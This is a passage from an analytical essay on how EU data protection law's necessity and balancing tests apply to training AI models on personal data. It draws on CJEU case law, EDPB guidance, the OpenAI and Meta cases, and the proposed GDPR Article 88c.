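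A controller who proves that masking personal details ruins its model has not yet proved that it needs the real ones, because invented details might work instead. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) compares masking with invented replacements by training a program to recognise names and similar details in text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program scored 0.000 when trained on masked text, because it had never seen an example of what it was looking for. It scored 0.506 with random invented details and 0.346 with a mixed method. The test used only 40 documents, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap between masking and random invented details is large.

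Removing some people's details from the training data and retraining the model can also make it reveal other people's details that it had not revealed before, according to *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025).

### Removing duplicates

Web collections contain many copies of the same text, so minimisation can reduce memorisation as well as the amount of data. *Merlin* (2026) summarises findings that exact copies made up between 6.7% and 21.67% of three large collections, and that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation by about ten times. Each near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much memorisation as an exact copy. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that removing exact duplicates cut its documents by about 17% and still left 40 billion.

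Removing duplicates usually improves model quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual collection of web text, compares models for several languages trained on 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before and after removing duplicates. The models generally improved, though some languages gained little or nothing. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that exact repeats measurably harm models, which matters more now that developers have used up most high-quality public text and train on the same material several times.

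*xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) cites findings that removing duplicates very aggressively lowers quality, probably because the number of copies partly reflects a document's importance. Many developers therefore keep some near-duplicates.

Removing exact copies from a training dataset is one of the clearest examples of a less intrusive alternative in the legal sense. It reduces a known risk and generally improves the model, so a developer has little defence for leaving the copies in. It does not reduce the number of people in the dataset, because one copy of each post remains. According to *RAT-Bench* (2026), developers still cannot guarantee that a model will not memorise a sensitive passage in its training data.

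### Invented data

Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data, would be an ideal alternative if it worked as well and revealed nothing about real people. The ICO is cautious on both points. Developers generally need some real data to make synthetic data realistic, and the law still applies to processing that real data. If the real dataset includes one person who is unusually tall, rich and old, a realistic synthetic dataset may include someone similar, and an outsider could infer from this that the real person was in the original. Changing the synthetic data enough to prevent this may make it useless for training.

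*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise concludes that text is not private merely because a model generated or rewrote it. Developers can add a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the result, usually by adding random noise during training. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) tested five language models trained with this guarantee on two collections of sensitive texts, one about autopsies and one about suicide, and found that the guarantee made their writing worse. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so stronger models may well do better today. The study judged the output only with automatic measures.

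Before using or rejecting synthetic data, a provider therefore has to check their quality on its own test questions and look for traces of real people in the generated text. The housing chatbot is an easier case, because a generator could write tenants' questions from published laws without using any real conversations.

### Models without a single error rate

All these measurements assume that someone can decide what counts as an error. For the housing chatbot, lawyers can mark the answers. A general-purpose model translates, writes programs and discusses illnesses, and less data may harm one ability while leaving another unchanged or improving it.

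*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example, though it concerns personal details in prompts rather than training data. Masking these details generally lowered performance, especially in the more capable models. Scores collapsed on a test of finding answers in supplied documents. They consistently improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, possibly because the models had fewer names to attach false facts to. A developer could therefore make privacy look ruinous to performance or beneficial by choosing which test to report.

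One remedy is to choose a list of tests before training and report the results of all of them. Another is to measure each source of data separately, by training small models with and without, say, the forum posts. Developers already make such comparisons for their own purposes. The *FineWeb2* runs on duplicates used about a fortieth as many tokens as the 15 trillion used to train *Apertus*. A developer that can run such tests to find out whether duplicates hurt quality can probably also run them to find out whether 20 years of forum posts help. Results from small runs may not hold for large ones, as with the overoptimistic forecasts in the ratings experiments, and a source that adds nothing in English may matter in Lithuanian. Without such measurements, the developer has to justify each source and kind of data by argument alone.

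## Weighing the purpose against the intrusion

Suppose a larger test had shown that using the housing chatbot's archive of 300,000 conversations clearly worked better than every less intrusive method. The provider would have passed the necessity test, but the law might still forbid it to use the archive. The remaining step, balancing, is to decide whether the purpose justifies the harm to the people concerned.

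### Why balancing comes last

The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidelines on proportionality (EDPS, 2019), which complement the necessity toolkit, set a fixed order for testing a measure against the Charter's conditions. The measure must have a clear basis in law, respect the essence of the right, pursue an objective of general interest, be necessary and be proportionate. If it fails one condition, the assessor does not go on to the next. The guidelines address people who draft EU laws, but a company that relies on legitimate interest also assesses purpose, necessity and balancing in that order.

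Testing necessity before balancing prevents an important purpose from justifying an unnecessary measure. If the conversations of 6,000 willing users improve the chatbot as much as everybody's would, the value of correct legal advice is not a reason to collect the rest. An assessor who balanced first could easily miss this, because preventing evictions seems to outweigh almost any amount of data collection.

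A measure can also pass the necessity test and then fail the balancing test. Meta's "product improvement" justification came close to this, since the CJEU raised doubts about it only at the balancing step.

The CJEU often combines the necessity and balancing steps, as it did in the phone records cases, but an assessor should write them up separately because they call for different remedies. A controller that fails on necessity has to switch to the less intrusive method, while one that fails on balance has to narrow its plan, add safeguards or abandon the plan.

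### Describing the benefit and the intrusion separately

The EDPS recommends describing the benefit and the intrusion in full before comparing them. The benefit depends on how important the aim is and how far the measure would achieve it. If an existing measure already serves the same aim, only the added benefit counts. For example, if a company's existing checks catch 85 of every 100 stolen accounts and a new log would raise that to 90, the benefit to weigh is the additional five.

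The description of the intrusion covers several points:

- how many people the measure affects, including bystanders
- how much data the controller takes, how long it keeps them, and whether they include sensitive data
- whether the data come from a confidential relationship, such as that between lawyer and client
- whether the controller builds profiles or lets an error-prone system make decisions
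- whether the people are vulnerable
- which other rights suffer, such as freedom of expression

An intrusion can be slight for each person and still harm society, for example if people stop discussing politics because they feel watched. The EDPS concedes that such harm is hard to quantify but wants lawmakers to take it into account.

How much the data contributes to an aim matters as much as the aim itself, as a 2018 CJEU case shows. A man sought asylum in Hungary because of his sexual orientation, and the authorities ordered a psychologist's report based on personality tests. Deciding who needs protection is important, but the tests could give only an indication of his orientation, and officials could judge whether his account was consistent and plausible without them. The court called the intrusion particularly serious and ruled out such reports.

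Nobody can weigh the purpose against the intrusion if the description of either has large gaps. The EDPS gives the example of the draft agreement on sending air passengers' data to Canada, whose vague data categories made it unclear how large the intrusion was.

When a measure's purpose doesn't justify its intrusion, the EDPS suggests narrowing the measure or adding safeguards, such as human review of automated decisions or an expiry date. The drafters then have to repeat both the necessity and proportionality tests. This is sensible because a version with safeguards is a less intrusive alternative, so the original may fail the necessity test too.

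### A stolen phone and two grades of intrusion

Assessors need a way to weigh a purpose against an intrusion, and the CJEU has developed one for police access to phone data. In February 2015, a robber in Spain injured Mr Hernandez Sierra and took his wallet and phone. The police wanted phone companies to disclose which numbers had been active on the stolen handset over 12 days, and who owned the SIM cards. The investigating magistrate refused, partly because Spanish law reserved such data for offences punishable by more than five years in prison.

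In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the CJEU held that police access to personal data interferes with privacy even if the information is harmless and nobody is inconvenienced. The interference is serious if the data, taken as a whole, allow "precise conclusions" about someone's private life, and only the fight against serious crime can justify it. Fighting crime in general is enough to justify an interference that is not serious.

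The police had asked only for phone numbers, names and, if need be, addresses. Without records of calls or locations, these details do not reveal whom the owners talked to or where they went. The interference was therefore not serious, and the police could have the data whether or not the robbery counted as a serious crime.

The Spanish court had also asked how heavy the possible sentence must be for a crime to count as serious, and whether three years in prison was enough, a threshold it thought covered most offences. The CJEU did not have to answer, but the answer would have decided the case if the police had asked for data on the phone's movements.

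### File sharing and the 2024 ruling

By 2020 the Court had turned this method into a scale of data types. Robinson (2025) sets out the scale and the Court's 2024 change to it in *A 'necessary and limited development' of the data retention case law*. The table leaves out national security, where states have more latitude.

| Data that phone and internet companies hold | Who may a law make them cover in advance? | To fight which crimes? |
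|---|---|---|
| Content of communications | Nobody | None |
| Records of calls, connections and locations | Targeted people or areas | Serious crime |
| IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) | Everyone | Serious crime only, until 2024; since then any crime, if companies store them separately |
| Names and addresses of customers | Everyone | Any crime |

The change came from a French scheme against illegal file sharing. Organisations of copyright holders collect the IP addresses of people who seem to be sharing films or music unlawfully, and pass them to Hadopi, a public authority that became part of the media regulator Arcom in 2022. The authority asks internet providers who was using each address. It sends that person a warning, then a second one if they do it again within a year, and may then refer the case to prosecutors. The charge may be gross negligence, with a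 fine of up to €3,000, or counterfeiting, with up to three years in prison. Four associations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the scheme.

All the judges of the CJEU sat together, which they do only in exceptionally important cases. They held that keeping everyone's IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference. The CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) allows the authority to identify people from their addresses on four conditions:

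- Internet providers keep identity data, IP addresses and other records in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a profile, and for no longer than strictly necessary.
- The authority uses the data only to identify suspects. Its officials may not track people's browsing or reveal which files they shared, except to prosecutors.
- Before officials link the name of a repeat offender to the titles of the shared works, a court or independent body reviews the request. Software alone may not do this.
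- An independent body regularly checks the system for abuse and for accuracy.

The review exists because a list of film titles may reveal someone's politics, religion or sexual orientation. Robinson explains that if the reviewer finds that linking a person to the titles would allow precise conclusions about their private life, the request can succeed only where the suspected offence is serious. A state may treat counterfeiting as serious, but the reviewer must refuse a request that concerns gross negligence, even if the authority has no other way to pursue the case. In that situation the measure is necessary but fails on balance.

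How data is stored now affects how serious an intrusion is. Storing IP addresses counts as a serious interference if someone can combine them with other records, and as a lesser one if a watertight separation prevents this. The ruling concerns laws on telecoms data, but a chatbot provider can apply the same idea by storing account names separately from conversations and logging each time someone links them.

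In *The Unbearable Lightness of Interfering with the Right to Privacy* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Marco Mauer objects that after classing the retention as non-serious, the Court never weighed the loss of online anonymity against the value of prosecuting minor offences, and that it ignored quick freeze. He grants that a more sympathetic reader could see the ruling as refining *Digital Rights Ireland*, which rested on people's feeling of constant surveillance.

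The judges' reason was the risk of "systemic impunity" for offences committed online if nobody could trace an address. That is a fair argument about file sharers, who leave few other traces. But quick freeze works only if the provider still has the record when the order arrives, so the strength of the argument depends on how long providers keep such records for their own purposes, which the Court should have examined.

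### The essence of a right

No crime justifies a law that makes companies keep the content of everyone's communications, because such a law would violate the essence of the right to privacy. The Charter requires every limitation on a right to respect its essence, so a measure that violates it is unlawful, and there is no need to weigh the measure's purpose against the intrusion.

The CJEU first found such a breach in 2015, in a case that Max Schrems brought over data transfers to the United States. It held that legislation giving public authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. The retention of phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland* had not done so. Legislation that gives people no legal means to see, correct or delete their data violates the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

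Scholars disagree about whether the concept of a right's essence adds anything to the proportionality test. *The Essence of the Fundamental Rights to Privacy and Data Protection* (Brkan, 2019) describes two theories. On the absolute theory, every right has an untouchable core that is not subject to the test. On the relative theory, a measure that destroys the core would always fail the test anyway, so the concept is redundant. Brkan calls the Court's reasoning on essence a "muddled maze". She prefers the absolute theory, partly because the Charter mentions essence and proportionality in separate sentences, and would apply the concept only in rare and blatant cases.

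The absolute theory's one practical advantage is that a government cannot escape it by citing a worse threat. Its weakness is that someone has to draw the boundary. The ECtHR, for instance, accepted bulk interception of content in principle in *Big Brother Watch*. A law requiring chatbot providers to store every conversation for the police would probably test that boundary in the EU, but a provider that logs conversations on its own initiative faces the ordinary balancing test.

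### What a company has to weigh

Private controllers have no scale of data types to consult. Their main guide is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest, adopted in final form on 10 November 2026. Under these guidelines, legitimate interest is neither a last resort nor a default for companies that find the other grounds inconvenient. The controller must complete and document the assessment before it starts processing. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time, so a company cannot collect data for a product it might one day build.

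For the balancing test, the EDPB lists the nature and source of the interest, the impact on people, their reasonable expectations, and any further measures that limit the impact. The table breaks these factors down into questions, with answers for the housing chatbot.

| Factor | Question | The archive of 300,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Would people have foreseen this use? | Tenants wanted an answer, and few would have expected to train a model |
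| Kind of data | How private are they? | Debts, illnesses and quarrels |
| Scale | How many people, over how long? | Every Lithuanian user since the launch |
| Bystanders | Does it affect people who never used the service? | Neighbours and landlords whom users mention |
| Children | Are any of the people under 18? | Some, in conversations about families |
| Power | Can people refuse without losing something they need? | A tenant facing eviction may have no other free advice |
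| Effects | What could happen to people, good or bad? | The model might repeat private details, but future tenants would get better answers |

What people expect depends mostly on their relationship with the controller. Under recital 47 of the GDPR, people's interests may override the controller's, particularly where those people do not reasonably expect further processing. A line in a privacy notice helps, but it cannot by itself make people expect a surprising use.

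Children are the only group that Article 6(1)(f) mentions. The EDPS cites *S. and Marper*, in which the ECtHR thought that keeping police records of unconvicted people could be especially harmful to minors because their development and integration in society are important. If a service appeals to children, a provider that doesn't know its users' ages should assume that some of them are children.

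On these facts the provider would probably lose. The benefit is real, but the people affected are in a weak position and told the chatbot things they would not tell a stranger. The provider's best hope is to change these facts by adding safeguards.

### Safeguards that add weight

Only measures that go beyond a company's legal duties can help its case when its purpose is weighed against the intrusion. The EDPB refers to "(additional)" measures, and in its consultation draft of October 2024 it said expressly that steps the GDPR already requires do not count. Listing data security, deletion when the purpose ends or answers to access requests as safeguards therefore does not improve a company's position, since every controller must provide these anyway.

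Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interest for reasons related to their particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It may therefore have to balance its interests against people's twice, once for everybody before it starts and again for each person who objects, when it needs stronger reasons. Because the law already grants the right to object, that right doesn't strengthen the controller's case in the first balance. The controller can strengthen its case by offering every user an opt-out that requires no reasons, a month before training starts.

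The housing chatbot's provider could also remove names and addresses, leave out conversations that mention health, and test whether the finished model repeats anything from the archive. Data minimisation may already require some of these steps. The EDPB's draft on web scraping raises the same difficulty, because it treats leaving out certain categories of data both as a way to comply with data minimisation and as a mitigating measure in the balance. A controller should not count the same filter for both. Leaving out the health conversations is a duty if the purpose never required them, but a concession if they would have improved the model, in which case the provider should record how leaving them out affected the model.

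### Is the result predictable?

Critics of balancing object that judges can reach either result, because there is no common unit for comparing a burglary with a loss of privacy. The treatment of IP addresses in EU law supports them. In 2020 the CJEU treated the retention of everyone's addresses as a serious interference. In the file-sharing case, Robinson reports, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar first called the interference serious but justified, since an address may be the only clue to an online offence. Less than a year later, in a second opinion on the same scheme, he considered the interference to be of limited seriousness. He also wrote that the Court's case law "bears all the hallmarks of a somewhat case-by-case approach".

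The reply is that a grade constrains judges once they have chosen it. After *Ministerio Fiscal*, no court can give the police a detailed record of someone's movements to investigate a trivial theft. The grade also depends on what somebody could learn from the data, which the parties can dispute with evidence. The reply is only partly convincing, because judges now use their discretion when they choose the grade. Governments also have a reason to reclassify minor offences as serious. Robinson reads another judgment of the same day, on phone records in cases of aggravated theft, as an attempt to discourage this.

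Companies get less help, because the EDPB doesn't assign weights to its factors and nobody has ranked commercial purposes the way the Court has ranked crimes. The trade publication PPC Land reports that in an EDPB case digest, most controllers that relied on legitimate interest failed the balancing test. The digest doesn't show how often companies fail in general, since disputes that reach a regulator are unlikely to be typical.

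The United Kingdom has dropped the balancing step for some purposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a legal ground to the UK's version of the GDPR for processing that is necessary for a "recognised legitimate interest". The list covers national security, public security and defence, emergencies, crime, safeguarding vulnerable people, and requests from bodies that need the data for a public task. A company relying on a listed interest must show necessity but does not have to weigh its purpose against people's rights. Ministers can add to the list by regulation. Other interests, including direct marketing and network security, must still meet all three conditions.

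This makes the outcome easier to predict, but it relies on the necessity test to prevent disproportionate intrusion, which the test is poorly suited to do. It compares ways of reaching an aim and does not consider whether the aim justifies the intrusion. If reading every user's messages were the only way to catch a handful of petty frauds, the measure could pass. The balancing step in the EU's version would almost certainly stop it. British rules on data minimisation and sensitive data would still limit how much the company could read and keep. A British provider that also offers its chatbot to people in the EU must still carry out the balancing for those users.

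## Personal data for training general-purpose models

The assessment is harder for a general-purpose model because it has no single task like the housing chatbot's, and its developer usually has no contact with the people whose words it uses. This section uses the EDPB's example of a training corpus as its test case. The corpus contains posts from social media and discussion forums going back 20 years, without direct identifiers.

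### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 30 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no legal ground for collecting it on a massive scale to train its models. It also objected to false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

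In April the Garante told OpenAI, among other things, to stop relying on the contract ground for training and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. The objection to the contract ground was hard to dispute, because people whose forum posts end up in a corpus have no contract with the developer. OpenAI published more information, added a form for objecting to training, and restored the service on 28 April.

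The Garante's investigation of OpenAI ended in December 2024 with a fine of €15 million and an order to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal ground and had breached its duty of transparency. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. Because the company had since established itself in Ireland, the Garante passed the file to the Irish authority.

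A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. Even before these rulings, the decision gave other developers little guidance on how a timely assessment would have come out, because it faulted OpenAI for not settling on a legal ground in time.

### What interest a general-purpose model serves

National data protection authorities had no common position on training general-purpose models with personal data when the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024. The EDPB issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. The opinion gives authorities general considerations and does not assess any company. Apart from a reminder of the mixed-dataset rule from the *Meta* case, it does not cover sensitive data, the point on which a web corpus is most legally vulnerable.

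Identifying a legitimate interest is the easy step. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant or a fraud detection system can be one. It expects some detail about the purpose even at an early stage, such as the type of model, its expected functions, and whether the developer plans to sell it or keep it in-house. For a general-purpose model whose uses are not yet settled, the EDPB's 2026 draft on web scraping recommends stating whether the objective of development is, for instance, commercial or scientific.

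"To develop a commercial general-purpose model" would satisfy that recommendation, but it is almost as open-ended as "to improve our services". To pass the next step, a developer also has to state how good the model needs to be.

### Could the model be built with less personal data?

Under the EDPB's opinion, using personal data is unnecessary if the developer can also achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. How strict this is depends on how well the alternative must work, and the EDPB cites two standards without choosing between them. The main text uses the CJEU's formula, under which the alternative must work "just as effectively". A footnote quotes Advocate General Maduro's opinion in *Huber*, where it was enough for the alternative "to be able to perform adequately".

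For a language model, the two standards probably lead to opposite results. A model trained only on statutes, old books and encyclopedia articles about things other than living people might write decent prose but still be poor at slang, recent events and everyday advice. It may be adequate for many uses, but it is not as effective as a model also trained on personal data. Since the Court has repeated its own formula and not Maduro's, a developer will usually pass this part of the test, and the dispute will then be about how much personal data is necessary.

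The EDPB is more demanding on this point. In its draft, it says that data minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data, but that narrowing the collection criteria "may be crucial" to meeting the necessity condition. It distinguishes targeted scraping, which follows set criteria such as a language or a topic, from untargeted scraping, in which a crawler follows every link it finds. An untargeted crawler can start from a short list of pages and reach a large part of the internet, leaving the developer with little idea whose data it has taken.

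Before collecting anything, the developer should:

- consider synthetic data
- define precise criteria and map what the sources contain
- filter out unneeded categories, such as bank transactions and locations
- leave out sites used mainly by minors
- leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt

During and after collection, the developer should filter out phone numbers and other personal data with a recognisable format and, where feasible, replace or pseudonymise the rest. The experiments on masking showed that these filters miss names and can damage the model.

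The alternatives also depend on whether the developer knows the people concerned. The EDPB refers to the Dutch tennis judgment, in which the CJEU suggested asking the members first. A company that trains on its own users' posts or chats can ask them, so the necessity test is harder for it to pass than for a scraper, which can't.

### Balancing for people the developer has never met

The EDPB lists several harms besides leaks. People lose control over what they wrote. They may write less freely if they expect everything they post to end up in a model, particularly if a model connected to a search tool could work out who is behind a pseudonym. Voice and image models add the risk of convincing fakes. Benefits to the people concerned, such as easier access to information or education, are weighed against these harms.

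What people could reasonably expect matters a great deal. In the EDPB's examples, people can expect developers to use their posts if a platform is freely accessible, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training. Most of the forums in a 20-year corpus fall between these examples because, in 2008, they had no reason to mention AI training.

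Two further examples illustrate possible outcomes of the balancing test. An organisation that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no measures against misuse cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible sources where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. A developer using a forum corpus would struggle to meet the first condition, since people on forums write about their relatives, colleagues and neighbours, who have not made that information public themselves.

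Developers can improve the balance with measures that the law does not already require. The EDPB's suggestions include:

- a waiting period between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can object
- an opt-out that needs no reasons
- deletion on request even where the GDPR does not demand it
- a way to report that a model has repeated someone's personal data

None of these measures helps people who don't know they are in the corpus. A scraper may not have to inform everyone individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB then requires it to publish the information, and considers it good practice to provide a searchable list of the pages scraped. Without such a list, an opt-out form mostly helps people who already follow the subject.

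France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took much the same approach a year before the EDPB's draft. In guidance published in June 2025, it accepted legitimate interest as a ground for training and told developers who scrape data to set collection criteria beforehand, discard irrelevant data at once and exclude sites that use technical means to object to scraping.

*Regulating the irreversible*, privacyworld.blog's commentary on the draft, fairly criticizes the EDPB for requiring scrapers to meet an accountability duty that they may have no clear way to meet. The EDPB itself concedes that a scraper may be unable to determine what personal data it holds, and that it is "not obvious" how the scraper could then meet the duty. But the EDPB could hardly have waived it, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR has no exception for controllers who collect too much data to keep track of.

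### Whether the finished model contains personal data

If a finished model contained no personal data, the GDPR would apply to collecting the data and training the model, but not to the model itself. Some authorities came close to this view. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold only statistical relations between fragments of words.

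The EDPB rejected the general claim that models trained on personal data are anonymous. It wrote that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and may be extractable. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from it and the likelihood that personal data appear in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for them, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessment covers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot count as anonymous.

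Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB tells them to look at the developer's choice of data sources, filtering, training methods such as differential privacy, tests against known attacks, and records of all this. Filters on a model's answers reduce only the likelihood that queries will reveal personal data, since anyone who holds the model itself can bypass them. A model that anybody can download therefore has to meet a stricter standard than one that only a company's employees can use. Passing the attack tests is limited evidence of anonymity because it shows resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried. If the records don't support the claim of anonymity, the authority may find that the developer has failed its accountability duty.

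Two copyright rulings from November 2025 differed on whether a model contains its training data. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not itself a copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of several German songs, because simple prompts had reproduced them. Copyright law has its own definition of a copy, and neither case concerned personal data. Still, the Munich court examined the models' output, and the EDPB asks authorities to do much the same.

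### What follows if the training was unlawful

An authority that finds the training unlawful can impose a fine or a temporary restriction, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is not possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The EDPB wants authorities to consider milder remedies, such as retraining, and the technical and financial feasibility of each measure.

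The consequences for the later use of the model depend on who uses it and what it contains.

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the same company uses it | Authorities decide case by case; the earlier breach counts against the company in any new balancing test |
| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company must have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach |
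| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach does not affect it |

The outcome in the last row creates an awkward incentive. A developer could collect data unlawfully, train a model on it, make the model anonymous and keep the commercial benefit, while risking a fine for the first stage. The defence is that the GDPR protects people, so once a model really reveals nothing about anyone, there is no one left to protect. That defence depends on proof that the model is anonymous. National law may also be stricter. Italy's data protection code, which the EDPB mentions in a footnote, bans the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

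### Sensitive data that filters miss

Even a careful developer will collect some remarks about illness, religion or politics, and under the mixed-dataset rule one such remark can bring the whole corpus under the prohibition in Article 9. None of the exceptions fits well when a remark is about someone other than the person who wrote it.

In its draft, the EDPB seeks a solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about Google's search engine. People had asked Google to remove links to pages that contained sensitive information about them. The CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when somebody asks it to remove a link, but it need not check the whole web in advance.

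The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can be relevant to training data, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists some of the conditions. The processing must be similar in relevant ways to a search engine's. The sensitive data must be incidental, residual and collected unintentionally, and it must be difficult or impossible to assess whether the collection includes such data. The developer must take measures to prevent the collection and dissemination of sensitive data, and must examine each case separately. The CNIL similarly advises that accidental collection is not unlawful in itself if the developer filtered beforehand and deletes the sensitive data it finds.

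Waiting for complaints is workable for a search engine like Google because it can remove a link within minutes, but a developer cannot easily remove a person's data from a trained model, as the EDPB says. In the developer's favour, a search engine returns everything about a named person on request, and a well-filtered model usually doesn't. Nobody knows yet which difference the CJEU would consider more important.

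### The Cologne judgment on Meta

The first notable court test came in Germany. In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts and comments of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and on their conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Meta excluded private messages, and users could object through a form or make their posts non-public. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25).

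The judges held that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder means would be equally effective, because training requires large amounts of data, which nobody can anonymise reliably and completely. In the balancing step they relied heavily on Opinion 28/2024. Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find. It had announced its plans in 2024, informed users in its apps, and removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

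The reasoning on necessity is thin. Meta cannot fully anonymise its users' posts, so an anonymous copy of the same data is not available. But this does not show that Meta needs every public post by every adult user, or that text from other sources would work less well. Meta also has a direct relationship with its users, so the tennis judgment raises the question of why it could not ask them first. The best answer is that most people ignore such requests, which would leave a small and unrepresentative sample. That may well be true, but Meta could have tested it.

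The court treated sensitive data that users had published about themselves as manifestly made public. For posts about other people, it borrowed from *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition on processing such data takes effect only when the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. The wording of the *Meta* judgment contains no such condition, and the Cologne court did not refer the question to the CJEU. Someone whose illness is described in another person's Facebook post would also have to discover the post before they could ask for removal.

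The court also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts very large platforms from combining a user's data across services. It held that putting posts from both platforms into one training set was not such a combination.

Data protection authorities also disagreed about Meta's plan. The Irish authority, which is responsible for Meta, had reviewed the plan, obtained changes to the notices and the objection form, and did not stop it. The Hamburg authority had begun its own urgent procedure but dropped it after the judgment because it thought a measure for Germany alone was the wrong way to settle a European disagreement. The consumer association still considered the training highly problematic.

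The judgment has limited value as a precedent because it was made in urgent proceedings, where judges examine the matter only summarily and the parties need only show that their factual claims are credible. The court had no expert evidence comparing training runs with and without the disputed posts. The ruling could not be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, but it does not bind a court that hears the full case. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation because the matter was no longer urgent, and did not decide whether the training was lawful.

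### The proposed AI article in the GDPR

The Data Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would settle some of these questions by adding Article 88c to the GDPR. The article begins "Where the processing of personal data is necessary for the interests of the controller", according to the software company SealMetrics, which reproduces the wording. Such processing could rest on legitimate interest in the context of developing and operating AI. People's rights may still override that interest under the proposal, which also gives them an unconditional right to object.

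Member states first rejected Article 88c in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without the article, and with the changes to the rules on sensitive data, it was hard to see any real simplification for AI. By October the article had returned as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the Council included it in its negotiating position.

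According to Cornelißen, the new text would confirm legitimate interest as a legal ground. It would also apply safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. There would be a narrow exception for sensitive data, which could be in the training set only incidentally and as a residue. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

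This would resolve the problem of leftover sensitive data largely in developers' favour, since a stray remark about an illness would no longer make the whole corpus unlawful. The Council offers a weaker right to object than the Commission did, since people who object under Article 21 have to give reasons.

#### Would necessity and balancing survive?

The privacy organisation noyb, which Max Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text makes any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, because it assumes that the company's interest prevails. This would include processing decades-old posts and data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. noyb also argues that the references to safeguards and to Article 21 add nothing, because those duties apply anyway.

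The Council presents the change as a clarification. White reports that the member states speak of clarifying the legal ground and of the "need to maintain appropriate safeguards". Cornelißen also reads the text as a clarification, with the balancing test staying because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

On the wording as reported, the Council has the stronger argument. A provision that refers to Article 6(1)(f) brings in all three of its conditions, so noyb's "automatically" goes too far. One of noyb's points is also not quite right if Cornelißen's account is accurate. Article 21 currently covers processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, so extending it to all AI processing would give some people a right they do not have today.

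But noyb raises a real problem. Judges tend to assume that lawmakers meant a new provision to change something, and if the conditions stay exactly the same, the most obvious thing left to change is how much weight they carry. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus* of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. Naming AI development as the purpose in law would also weaken the necessity test, because the method would become part of the purpose and the test would no longer consider milder ways of providing the same service without a trained model. Spain evidently saw a risk here. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, it wanted companies to still have to justify using real data.

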